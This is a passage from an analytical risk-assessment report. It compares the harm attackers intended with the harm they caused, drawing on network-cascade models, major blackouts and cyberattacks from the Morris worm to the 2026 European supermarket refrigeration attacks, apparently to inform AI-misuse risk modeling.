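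If real systems behaved like this, moderate failures in the past would give little warning of a collapse. But losing 39 percent of all nodes is not a small disturbance, and a small one causes a collapse only when the networks are already sparse. With an average of 2.5 links per node, losing about 2 percent of nodes would be enough. With fewer than about 2.45, the two networks can't hold together even before any nodes are lost.

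The model also reversed a standard result about single networks. When some nodes have many more links than others, a single network usually withstands random failures better, but a pair of interdependent networks withstands them worse. If the average number of links per node stays the same, a wider spread means more nodes with very few links, which are easily cut off.

#### When a neighbor absorbs the load

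In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, a link between networks can only pass on failure. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a model in which an overloaded node sheds its load onto its neighbors, which may then become overloaded too. Links between networks can also help in this model, because a second network can take some of the excess load.

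In simulations, adding a modest number of links between two networks cut the chance of a very large cascade in one of them by about 70 percent. Adding more links eventually raised that chance again, because overloads could spread from the neighboring network and because the larger system carried more total load. The extra load also made larger cascades possible across the two networks combined, even when each network was set up to limit its own cascades.

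A company that considers only its own losses could reasonably add connections that make a disaster for everyone more likely. An assessment that counts only the attacked firm's losses would also miss this added risk, and might record the connections as an improvement.

Brummitt and colleagues also found that measures that suppress small cascades can make the largest ones worse, much as putting out every small forest fire leaves more fuel for a big one. A system with fewer small failures is therefore not always safer.

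Their model is still very simple. Electricity doesn't spill from one node to the next like sand, though they did test the model on the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States. One of these grids averages only 2.4 links per node. Taken literally, the Buldyrev model implies that two random networks that sparse could not function if they depended on each other completely, which is a reason to doubt that real systems are so fragile.

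#### When the model includes the physics

When a power line fails, electricity shifts to other paths, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) compared simple network models with ones that calculate these flows. Using data on the Polish grid, they connected a power network of 2,383 nodes to an imaginary communication network that operators could use to spot overloads and reduce demand. They then disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random.

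| Model | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Simple network model, in which links only spread failures | More vulnerable |
| Power flows, with backup batteries for communications | Less vulnerable |
| Power flows, with communications that may fail when power does | Less vulnerable |
| Power flows, with generators and customers cut off as soon as communications fail | More vulnerable |

Coupling helped when the communication network was useful during a cascade and couldn't easily bring down the grid. Korkali and colleagues consider the last model unrealistic, because engineers try to stop failures from passing between the two systems, and use it as a warning about bad design.

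In a separate comparison without any communication network, however, the grid was much more vulnerable in the physics-based power-flow model than in a simple contagion model. An assessor who uses a generic network model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the grid's vulnerability.

Korkali and colleagues assumed that failures start at random and that the control system uses its measurements to choose the best response. Someone who had tampered with the communications might make those responses useless or harmful, and coupling could then lose its protective effect. The results show that coupling can reduce accidental cascades, but they are weaker evidence about deliberate ones.

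### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, the largest blackout in North American history cut off 61,800 MW of power in an area with about 50 million people, according to Dobson and colleagues. It was about twice the size of the largest blackout in the western record. Brummitt and colleagues recount that the 2003 blackout spread from Ohio to Michigan and then to Ontario and New York.

A joint US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to an Ohio utility that had let trees grow into its power lines. The utility also failed to notice that its system was deteriorating, partly because its alarm software had stopped working. The regional organization overseeing it lacked the information to step in. These problems were ordinary, and none alone would have suggested that New York was about to lose power.

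The health effects took years to establish. In 2012 the public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout had caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, most of them from disease rather than accidents. They reached this estimate by comparing the number of deaths with the normal number for the time of year. A list of people known to have died because of the blackout would have missed most of these deaths, as would an assessment that measured only lost business.

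### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on its official investigation, gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Spain |
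| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The main lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all of their demand. The combined loss was almost 90 times the first loss of 355 MW. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

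Voltage was rising, and generators disconnected when it got too high. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it up further, causing more generators to disconnect. In the branching model, this means λ had probably risen above 1. Emergency systems automatically cut off some customers, as designed, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

Voltage had been fluctuating since 10:30 that morning, before the first loss, and the panel found no single root cause. ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), lists power oscillations, gaps in voltage control, sudden reductions in output and generator disconnections among the factors that interacted. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that some critics blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy, an explanation the government and some experts rejected. The panel's findings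 don't support a simple version of either view. Many renewable generators were not set up to respond to changes in voltage, but the conventional plants that should have helped control it were not effective either.

Coupling spread the harm to Portugal, where no generators had disconnected until 12:33:18, but the rest of Europe was almost unaffected. In *Weathering the Storm*, a study of how the United States could protect its grid in wartime, Stockton (2026) argues that large interconnected grids nearly always keep blackouts short and contained, but that the same connections can spread one in seconds, as in 2003 and 2025. This is more consistent with the models of Brummitt et al. and Korkali et al. than with the idea that every connection adds risk.

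Maturana and Blackburn quote the panel's finding that the blackout was a "perfect storm of multiple factors". This describes the causes fairly, although Carreras and colleagues had complained years earlier that the press uses "perfect storm" for blackouts that the statistics suggest will happen occasionally. This was the first blackout in Europe to involve a cascade of rising voltage and generator disconnections, so past records contained no example of it. An engineer in early 2025 could have predicted that Europe would eventually have another very large blackout, but would have struggled to say when, where or how it would start.

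## What happened when cyberattacks spread further than intended?

Engineers can estimate how a blackout grows because utilities log their line outages, but nobody keeps a comparable log of how cyberattacks spread from one organization to the next. Still, for a handful of attacks, there is fairly good evidence of both what the attackers wanted and what happened. These include Dyn and four others, from 1988 to 2021, whose effects exceeded the attackers' intentions in quite different ways.

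### The Morris worm (1988)

In the fall of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how inadequate network security was. He wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so he tried to limit how much computing time it used and keep copies from piling up on one machine. It contained no commands to damage anything.

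Morris underestimated how often the worm would return to computers it had already reached. Copies accumulated until machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. When he realized what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost an estimated $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

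The evidence that Morris did not intend to crash computers is strong because much of it is in the program itself. Someone who wanted to crash them would have had no reason to limit the copying. But Morris deliberately weakened that limit to make the worm harder for other programmers to kill, so he accepted some risk of crashes. As with λ in the branching model, an error about the rate of spread led to a far larger error about the result.

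On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The court ruled that prosecutors had to show only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, and that the loss counted against him even if he hadn't intended it.

### The Düsseldorf hospital attack (2020)

In September 2020, attackers hit about 30 servers at University Hospital Düsseldorf with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. The hospital had to turn away emergency patients. But the attackers had addressed their note to Heinrich Heine University, with which the hospital is affiliated, asking it to get in touch and naming no price. When police told the attackers that they were endangering patients, the attackers handed over a key to unlock the data.

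Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Auf neuem Höchststand* (2020), a state parliament paper, reports that Cologne's chief prosecutor thought this supported the hypothesis that the attackers had meant to hit the university and had hit the hospital by accident. The evidence is weaker than in Morris's case. Nobody had reliably identified the attackers, and they may have thought of the hospital as part of the university. They could also have given up the key to avoid a more serious investigation. Still, state police found indications online that the suspected gang tried to avoid health care organizations and promised to unlock those organizations' data for free, which is consistent with an accident.

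The case became famous because a 78-year-old woman died. She was in a life-threatening condition on the night of September 11, when an ambulance had to take her to Wuppertal instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. Authorities opened a negligent homicide investigation, and DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported that the state justice ministry had suggested the delay caused her death. Several news outlets called it the first, or possibly the first, death from a cyberattack.

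Two months later, the Cologne prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that the attack had not killed her. Investigators had consulted doctors, obtained an autopsy and reconstructed events minute by minute, according to an article by the journalist William Ralston, quoted by Schneier (2020) in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," Hartmann told Ralston. He believed she was so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died at either hospital. This is a stronger finding than a failure to prove that the delay killed her. The original story continued to circulate, however, and Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, noted that Microsoft had just cited the death in a blog post about the dangers of cyberattacks.

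Counting this death as realized harm therefore overstates the harm. Still, the emergency department did not resume regular operation until September 23, and the hospital expected to need several weeks to restore all its data. In mid-October, prosecutors knew of no other medical complications that would justify widening the case, but they were looking for individual deaths or injuries they could attribute to a crime. A small rise in deaths among diverted patients, like the one researchers found in New York after the 2003 blackout, would show up only in a statistical comparison.

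### Colonial Pipeline (2021)

Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on the company's computer network. Colonial carries nearly half the fuel that the US East Coast consumes. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted some of the company's IT systems. Nobody at Colonial knew yet whether the malware had reached the systems that run the pipeline, so a control room supervisor ordered a halt. By 6:10, staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe.

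Colonial, not the attackers, shut down the pipeline. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a House committee that shutting everything down was the surest way to contain the damage when nobody knew where the attack had come from or how far it extended (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). In an NPR interview republished by the member station WGBH (2021), he explained that any employee could stop work if they saw a safety risk.

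The pipeline began returning to service on the evening of May 12. Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021) reports that the shutdown led to fuel shortages and higher prices across the eastern United States. The pipeline usually delivers 2.5 million barrels a day, so five days without deliveries would hold up 12.5 million barrels, or about 525 million gallons, although Colonial moved some fuel manually in the meantime. Upstream, the largest refinery in the country shut two of its units because of the outage. Drivers made the shortages worse by panic buying.

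According to Krebs (2021), DarkSide soon posted a statement that read, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." The group also promised to start checking the companies its partners wanted to attack, to avoid social consequences.

The Colonial Pipeline attackers had an obvious reason to apologize after attracting the attention of the FBI and the White House. In Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021), Lior Div, the head of the security company Cybereason, said the group apologized only because the backlash was hurting its business. The regret may well have been insincere, but Div's explanation makes it more believable that the group wanted money, not chaos. A gang that depends on extorting victims quietly has little to gain from a national fuel shortage.

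The gang didn't intend to cause shortages, but it did intend to disrupt Colonial badly enough to make it pay. It could easily have foreseen that a pipeline company might stop its pipeline and that shortages could follow. Its promise to begin checking targets suggests that nobody had thought much about this beforehand.

Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the US government later recovered. A risk model that included the ransom and the company's recovery costs, as SaferAI's ransomware model does, would have left out the fuel shortages.

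### NotPetya (2017)

NotPetya, a malicious program released on June 27, 2017, did far more measurable damage than the other three. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve study of its economic effects, describes it as an attempt by Russian military intelligence to cripple Ukrainian critical infrastructure. The program displayed a ransom demand, but its makers evidently wanted to disable systems more than to make money. They had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock victims' files, so they could not have restored the data even if a victim paid.

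NotPetya infected the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies and spread from there through the companies' networks. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Risk Outlook 2018* (2018) counts incidents in 65 countries. Crosignani and colleagues collected the costs reported by eight large public companies outside Ukraine and Russia.

| Company | Reported cost | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
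| Merck | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales, including some vaccine orders |
| FedEx | $400 million | European deliveries, with delays still continuing six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | Shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Worldwide food logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Transcription services for hospitals |
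| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Email, and sales delayed into the next quarter |
| WPP | $15 million | Advertising |

WPP suffered limited damage partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. Maersk limited the damage by improvising. Its staff handled most operations by hand, and shipping volume fell by only 20 percent while they reinstalled 45,000 PCs. Perrow would consider both cases examples of loose coupling.

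Nobody has confessed, so intent has to be inferred from who released NotPetya, what it did and where it started. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent. Alternatively, Russia may have been happy to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case some of the multinationals' losses were intended. But NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, which is hard to reconcile with careful planning. The attackers may not have cared where it spread. An assessor who counts only intended harm would leave out harm to which the attacker was indifferent.

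### How much did NotPetya cost the victims' customers?

The eight companies lost a total of $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues studied what happened to other businesses that depended on them. Using a database of almost a million customer-supplier relationships, they identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies.

A simple before-and-after comparison would not work, because profits rise and fall for many reasons. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

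Effect = (change in affected firms' profitability) − (change in similar unaffected firms' profitability)

Suppose two American medical equipment makers are similar in size, but one ships with Maersk and the other with a competitor that NotPetya didn't hit. If both were doing about equally well before June 2017 and Maersk's customer did worse afterward, the attack is a plausible reason. The researchers compared firms this way within the same country, industry and size group, using data from 2014 to 2018. The two groups had followed similar trends before the attack, which makes the comparison more credible.

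Affected customers' ratio of operating profit to assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median firm's ratio in the sample. The plausible range is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. Customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the company NotPetya hit showed no drop, while those with one to four showed a drop of 2.9 points.

The harm appears to have stopped with the direct customers, as the researchers found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the affected customers' own customers. In a branching process, this would be a cascade with many children and almost no grandchildren. Affected customers drew on their cash and borrowed from banks, so they avoided cutting jobs or investment. This was during an economic expansion, and in a recession they might have had less cash and found it harder to borrow.

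Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers of the companies NotPetya hit directly lost $7.3 billion, four times what those companies lost, and they consider this estimate conservative. I would put more weight on the finding that customers suffered than on the dollar figure.

The 1.3-point figure is an average over firms of very different sizes. Applying it to the assets of every affected customer would give a loss of more than $100 billion, which is hard to believe for an outage of a few weeks. The published total is far smaller, close to 1.3 *percent* of the customers' yearly profits. The four-to-one ratio therefore depends heavily on how one converts the average into dollars.

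The $1.8 billion and the $7.3 billion were probably both unintended, so the ratio is not realized harm divided by intended harm. The attackers wanted to cause damage in Ukraine, and the study leaves out Ukrainian organizations, along with hospitals, government agencies and private companies elsewhere.

### Was the spillover from Jaguar Land Rover as large?

In 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent nonprofit that rates the severity of major cyber incidents in the UK, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion (about $2.55 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

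According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, the Centre expected the carmaker to bear over half the cost. Suppliers, dealers and other businesses therefore lost less than £950 million in total, or under £190,000 each on average. An assessment that counted only the carmaker's losses could still have missed almost half the total.

As at Colonial, the shutdown was partly the victim's own decision. In a statement published in Insurance Times' *'Our retail and production activities have been severely disrupted,' says statement* (2025), the carmaker said it had proactively shut down its systems to limit the damage. The disruption then reached the carmaker's suppliers, whereas Crosignani and colleagues found no significant harm to suppliers after NotPetya. One likely reason for the difference is that a firm making parts for a particular car can't quickly sell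 them to someone else.

The attackers' intentions are much less clear than in the four earlier cases. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a loose hacking collective, and the trade body NFDA reports the Centre's view that it was focused on Jaguar Land Rover alone. This is some evidence that the attackers weren't aiming at the suppliers, but it doesn't establish how long they wanted the stoppage to last.

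The £1.9 billion is also a forecast. The Centre published it in October 2025, when it expected full recovery in January 2026 at the earliest. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025) quotes the Centre's warning that the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected operational technology or if production took longer than expected to recover.

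### Estimates for the whole economy

The research organization RAND tried to estimate such losses worldwide in *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018). Its model first estimates the value at risk in each industry and the direct costs of cyber incidents. It then uses statistics on what industries in more than 60 countries buy from one another to calculate "systemic" costs, the losses that pass between industries.

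Schneier (2018), who advised the project, reports in *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* that direct costs ranged from $275 billion to $6.6 trillion. Direct and systemic costs together ranged from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, or 1.1 to 32.4 percent of global economic output. The top of each range is more than 20 times the bottom because the results are highly sensitive to the assumptions.

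| Estimate | Direct losses | Losses to others | Losses to others per unit of direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, eight companies and their customers | $1.8 billion | $7.3 billion | About 4 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, UK only | Over half of £1.9 billion | Under half of £1.9 billion | Less than 1 |
| RAND, low end | $275 billion | $524 billion | 1.9 |
| RAND, high end | $6.6 trillion | $15.9 trillion | 2.4 |

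RAND's ratios vary less than its totals, but that doesn't make them more reliable, because they come largely from the same purchasing statistics, which describe normal trade. The real spillover can be smaller if customers find other suppliers or factories catch up on delayed orders a month later, or larger if an essential part runs short.

Newer work has not produced a settled multiplier. In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021) offer a theoretical framework for risks that spread across interdependent systems and say the problem needs further study. Lukosiute and colleagues' 2026 estimate for global cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, is below even RAND's lowest combined total. The two estimates cover different things, since RAND modeled cyber risk in general, but the gap is another reason not to apply a multiplier from the 2018 figures to a current estimate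 of misuse.

### How often do attacks escalate?

These attacks show how a cyberattack can do much more harm than the attacker wanted. But they are well known because they were large or had alarming consequences, so they can't show how often this happens.

Suppose criminals carry out 10,000 attacks and 10 of them escalate. If journalists and researchers cover all 10 but only one in 1,000 of the rest, they cover about 20 attacks in total. Half of the attacks they cover would involve escalation, although the true rate is one in 1,000.

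Academic case studies often select prominent attacks. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) examines seven "landmark" incidents in industries including retail, logistics, energy and health care. Such cases are useful for learning how disruption travels through a supply chain, but averaging their damage would greatly exaggerate the harm from an ordinary attack. Crosignani and colleagues chose NotPetya because it was the most damaging cyberattack in history, so the losses among its victims' customers are a poor basis for a general rule.

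Insurance Journal reports that a server DarkSide used held files from Colonial and from other ransomware operations then in progress, so the gang was attacking several organizations at about the same time. The Colonial attack emptied gas stations across several states and became a national emergency. The other attacks probably didn't cause comparable disruption, because one that did would also be well known.

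An accurate escalation rate needs a count of all the attacks that stayed small, which governments often don't have. After the Düsseldorf attack, members of the state parliament asked how many others had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure in the previous five years. The state government knew of no other such case at a hospital large enough to count as critical infrastructure. It knew of other attacks on health organizations but kept no specific statistics, and said a complete count would mean going through every cybercrime investigation by hand.

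#### The ordinary attack

In a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2024 financial stability report, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues analyzed data on more than 170,000 cyber incidents at about 90,000 companies. Most reported direct losses were small, around $0.5 million. The Nigerian news site Newmail quotes a median of about $0.4 million from the same analysis. According to the chapter, cyber incidents had not yet been systemic, meaning that none had threatened the financial system as a whole.

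Mexico Business News' *The IMF Warns of A Systemic Shock to the Financial Sector* quotes the IMF's estimate that the largest loss expected in most years had more than doubled since 2017, to $141 million in 2021. Barbosa and colleagues also warn of a growing risk of extreme losses of at least $2.5 billion. A $2.5 billion loss equals 5,000 losses of $0.5 million.

These data are a much better guide to ordinary incidents than a list of famous attacks, but they are also biased. They come from public sources such as news reports, regulators and breach notifications. Companies worried about their reputations may not disclose incidents, and many countries don't require them to. Small incidents are probably easier to hide than large ones, which would make the typical reported loss higher than the true typical loss.

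The data also exclude most of the harm to customers in the NotPetya study. The IMF researchers define direct losses as costs such as repairs, fines, ransoms and income lost while a company's operations are down. The indirect losses they count, such as reputational damage and lower productivity, also fall mainly on the company that had the incident. The figures therefore support the view that most attacks do modest damage to their victims, but they are weak evidence that spillover is small.

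Total harm can also be large without cascades. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks typically look for single events that cause large-scale harm, whereas cybercrime does its damage through many separate incidents. An assessor who corrected only for cascades could still miss this accumulated harm.

The effect of escalation on the average loss depends on how often attacks escalate, which nobody has measured. Suppose ordinary attacks cost $0.5 million each and an escalating one costs an extra $2.5 billion. If one attack in 5,000 escalates, the average loss doubles to $1 million. If one in 50,000 does, the average rises by only 10 percent. Either rate is consistent with almost every attack being small and a few becoming famous. If each escalating attack also cost other businesses as much as it cost the victim, a rate of one in 10,000 would double the average.

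## What does the record of attacks on physical equipment show?

At Maersk and Colonial, the losses began when office computers stopped working. Other attackers target operational technology directly. The most widespread recent examples are the attacks on supermarket refrigeration across Europe in the fall of 2026.

### The refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

On the night of October 11 to 12, attackers took over the cooling equipment of several hundred supermarkets in France and heated some of it to 50 degrees Celsius. Carrefour reported 80 affected stores, Intermarché's owner about 150, and Monoprix about 5 percent of its 490, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Fires started, food spoiled after hackers heat supermarket fridges in France*. The heating lasted six hours at the Intermarché stores. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed the same day that the attack had caused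 fires as well as food losses.

The first figures changed considerably over the next month. Reuters' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026) gives the early count of stores. The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026) gives later figures, citing the French security services on the fires. Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) repeats a French broadcaster's later estimate of the losses.

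| Measure | Reports from October 12 and 13 | Reports from November 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites affected | At least 350 | About 700 |
| Fires | At "several stores" | At least 15 |
| Financial losses | "Tens of millions of euros" | Several million euros |

The higher loss estimate came from Intermarché's chief executive on the day of the attack, before anyone could have added up the damage. The average loss per site was about €7,000 if the total was €5 million, or about €43,000 if it was €30 million. An estimate based on spoiled stock would leave out fire damage, repairs and lost sales.

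On November 2, similar attacks hit dozens of stores elsewhere in Europe. The Jerusalem Post's *Swedish, Belgian supermarket freezers, fridges targeted in cyberattack* lists the Swedish grocers ICA and Coop, two large groups in Belgium and Luxembourg, and 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland. ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) says stores in Italy and Estonia also reported problems, and it puts the cost of the spoiled food in the millions. A week later, attacks had been reported in at least nine countries besides France.

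The damage varied widely between shops. At an ICA store in Stockholm, the attack began at 2 a.m. and nobody noticed for hours. "Everything is destroyed," the sales manager told Reuters. At a butcher's shop in Athens, employees starting work at 4 a.m. spotted the problem, a technician regained control within two hours, and the meat was unharmed.

### What did the attackers want?

Investigators were puzzled that nobody demanded a ransom or claimed responsibility for the October attack. The British security specialist Ken Munro told Reuters that it could easily be "kids messing around." He asked why a state would hit only some French refrigerators when other countries had them too. He also thought the lack of a ransom demand suggested that the attackers didn't realize how much money the stores could lose.

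On November 9, France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators had found internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, words in Farsi, and techniques that matched earlier campaigns by a Revolutionary Guard unit called Shahid Kaveh (Poireault, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*, 2026). The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) connects the same unit to attacks on American industrial devices in 2024. An impostor could plant Farsi words or send traffic through Iran, so the matching techniques are probably better evidence, though a careful impostor could copy those too.

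Iran denied the accusation (McLaughlin and Rosman, *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France*, 2026). The French foreign minister spoke directly only about the attacks in France (Al-Monitor, *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*, 2026). Belgium's interior minister thought Iran was "very likely" responsible for the attacks on shops there, but its foreign minister thought the evidence was insufficient (Reuters, *Belgian ministers at odds over Iran's alleged role in refrigerator cyberattacks*, 2026).

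Even if investigators identified the attackers, they would still not know for certain how much harm the attackers intended. The French government described the October campaign as carried out purely for sabotage, which rules out extortion but doesn't specify how much damage the attackers wanted. The European Union's agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, called the attacks a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply and undermine consumers' confidence in it. No government had publicly identified the attackers when he said this on November 2, so he was inferring their intent from the choice of target.

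The fires are the most likely example of harm beyond what the attackers intended, but nobody has established whether the attackers wanted, expected or even considered them. Only about 2 percent of the sites had a fire, so the attackers mostly failed if they wanted to burn down stores. If they wanted only to spoil food, the fires were unintended.

An assessor can include the fires without knowing how likely each one was to kill someone. If the chance were 1 percent per fire, a figure invented for illustration, fifteen fires would carry a 14 percent chance of at least one death. An estimate that multiplied 700 sites by the average value of their spoiled food would omit that risk.

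### Do attackers understand the equipment they disrupt?

In December 2025, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published an advisory about pro-Russian hacktivists, who present their attacks as political action. It covers groups such as Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which have attacked water systems, food producers and energy companies. The agencies judge that these groups have limited skills and often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt. The groups intend physical damage but can't accurately predict what their attacks will do.

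This official judgment directly supports the idea that the harm attackers intend is a poor guide to the harm they cause. But it is general and does not measure how often the results were larger or smaller than the attackers wanted.

A few individual cases fit it. In 2024 Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of what it said was an attack on a French hydroelectric dam, but *Le Monde* found that the group had reached the controls of a small water mill. On the day the advisory came out, the US Department of Justice alleged that the same group had attacked a meat-processing plant in Los Angeles in November 2024, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and triggering a leak of ammonia, a toxic gas commonly used as an industrial refrigerant. As with the French fires, the allegation doesn't establish whether the attackers intended the leak or knew it was possible.

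The attackers at the mill did far less than they claimed, while those at the meat plant may have done more than they planned. Errors of this kind can raise the average harm even when they are equally likely in either direction. Suppose an attacker wants to cause $100,000 of damage and is equally likely to cause ten times as much or a tenth as much:

Average harm = ($1,000,000 + $10,000) / 2 = $505,000

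That is about five times the intended amount. But if four out of five attempts do nothing, the average over all attempts falls to $101,000, almost exactly what the attacker intended. An assessor therefore can't tell whether poorly informed attackers do more harm than they intend without knowing how often they fail, and victims may never notice or report a failed attempt.

Ignorance also limits the damage these groups can do. When the US Treasury sanctioned two members of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn in 2024, it said the group had caused no major damage partly because it lacked technical sophistication. An attacker who understood a plant better could predict the effects of an attack more accurately and could also do more harm.

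SaferAI left hobbyist attacks on infrastructure out of its risk models because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. The hacktivist cases suggest that fairly unskilled people sometimes can. These cases aren't a clear counterexample, however, because the Justice Department alleges that Russian military intelligence founded and funded the hacktivist group Cyber Army of Russia Reborn.

### When the harm fell short

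State-backed teams with much more skill have also failed to get the results they apparently wanted.

#### The Ukrainian grid, 2016

Shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, attackers cut power at a substation north of Kyiv. The grid company, Ukrenergo, put the loss at about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption at the time. Staff switched to manual control and restored power in about an hour.

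Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers intended the blackout as a first step toward a much longer outage. They had also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment, so the equipment might have suffered physical damage when staff hurried to reconnect it. This part of the attack failed because of mistakes in the attackers' software.

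His evidence comes from the design of the software, as does the best evidence of Morris's intentions in 1988. It is good evidence that the attackers wanted to disable the protective devices, but weaker evidence of how long they expected the damage to last. Nobody can know whether the plan would have worked without the mistakes.

US prosecutors later charged officers from one Russian military intelligence unit with both this attack and NotPetya, which followed six months afterward. The unit apparently did much less damage in Kyiv than it intended, and then NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, disrupted companies around the world. The unit was skilled, but it evidently couldn't reliably control the results of its attacks.

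#### Triton, 2017

In 2017 attackers gained access to the safety system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Such a system runs separately from the ordinary controls and shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous. The attackers' software, known as Triton, was meant to disable the safety system while the plant appeared to run normally. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the software instead caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the refinery down twice.

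The security firm FireEye investigated and concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident. The attackers may have wanted only the option to cause damage later, perhaps in a conflict.

Triton shows that intended and realized harm can be hard to compare even when investigators know a good deal about an attack. The damage was far less than an explosion or a release of toxic gas would have caused. But if the attackers wanted to stay hidden for the time being, they intended no disruption that day, so the refinery shutdown was more harm than they wanted. The harm can therefore count as more or less than intended, depending on whether the assessor compares it with the attackers' immediate aim or their eventual one.

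A risk model like SaferAI's counts damage only when every step of an attack succeeds, so it would record no loss from Triton, even though the refinery had to stop production twice.

#### Polish energy sites, 2025

On December 29, 2025, during winter weather, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, concluded in a January 2026 report that the attackers' purpose was purely destructive.

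The wind and solar farms lost their communications with the companies that run the local grids, and the attackers damaged some control equipment. But the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' program before it could interrupt the supply.

Of the three cases, the heating plant is the clearest example of attackers doing less harm than they intended, because CERT Polska concluded that they had tried to disrupt the plant and failed. Their aim at the wind and solar farms is less certain. They may have wrecked control equipment there to cause a blackout, or only to impose repair costs and demonstrate what they could do. If they wanted only the latter, they largely succeeded even though nobody lost power.

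Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that others associate with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET blamed a group associated with Russian military intelligence. An assessor inferring the intended harm from the attackers' past behavior would have to choose between the two groups' records.

### What kept the damage from growing?

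The safety system at the Saudi refinery caused an expensive accident but prevented a more dangerous one. Similarly, Intermarché's owner said it had discarded all the affected food to eliminate health risks, so the stores lost money but customers didn't eat meat that had spent hours in the heat. In these cases, as in the precautionary shutdowns at Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover, much of the recorded harm came from a sensible decision to avoid something worse.

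Assessors therefore have to consider the response when they read damage records. Two attacks could have the same potential to make people ill, but one might be recorded as a large financial loss because the store noticed the problem, and the other as a cluster of unexplained food poisoning. An assessor who looked only at financial losses would rank the first as worse.

#### Manual operation

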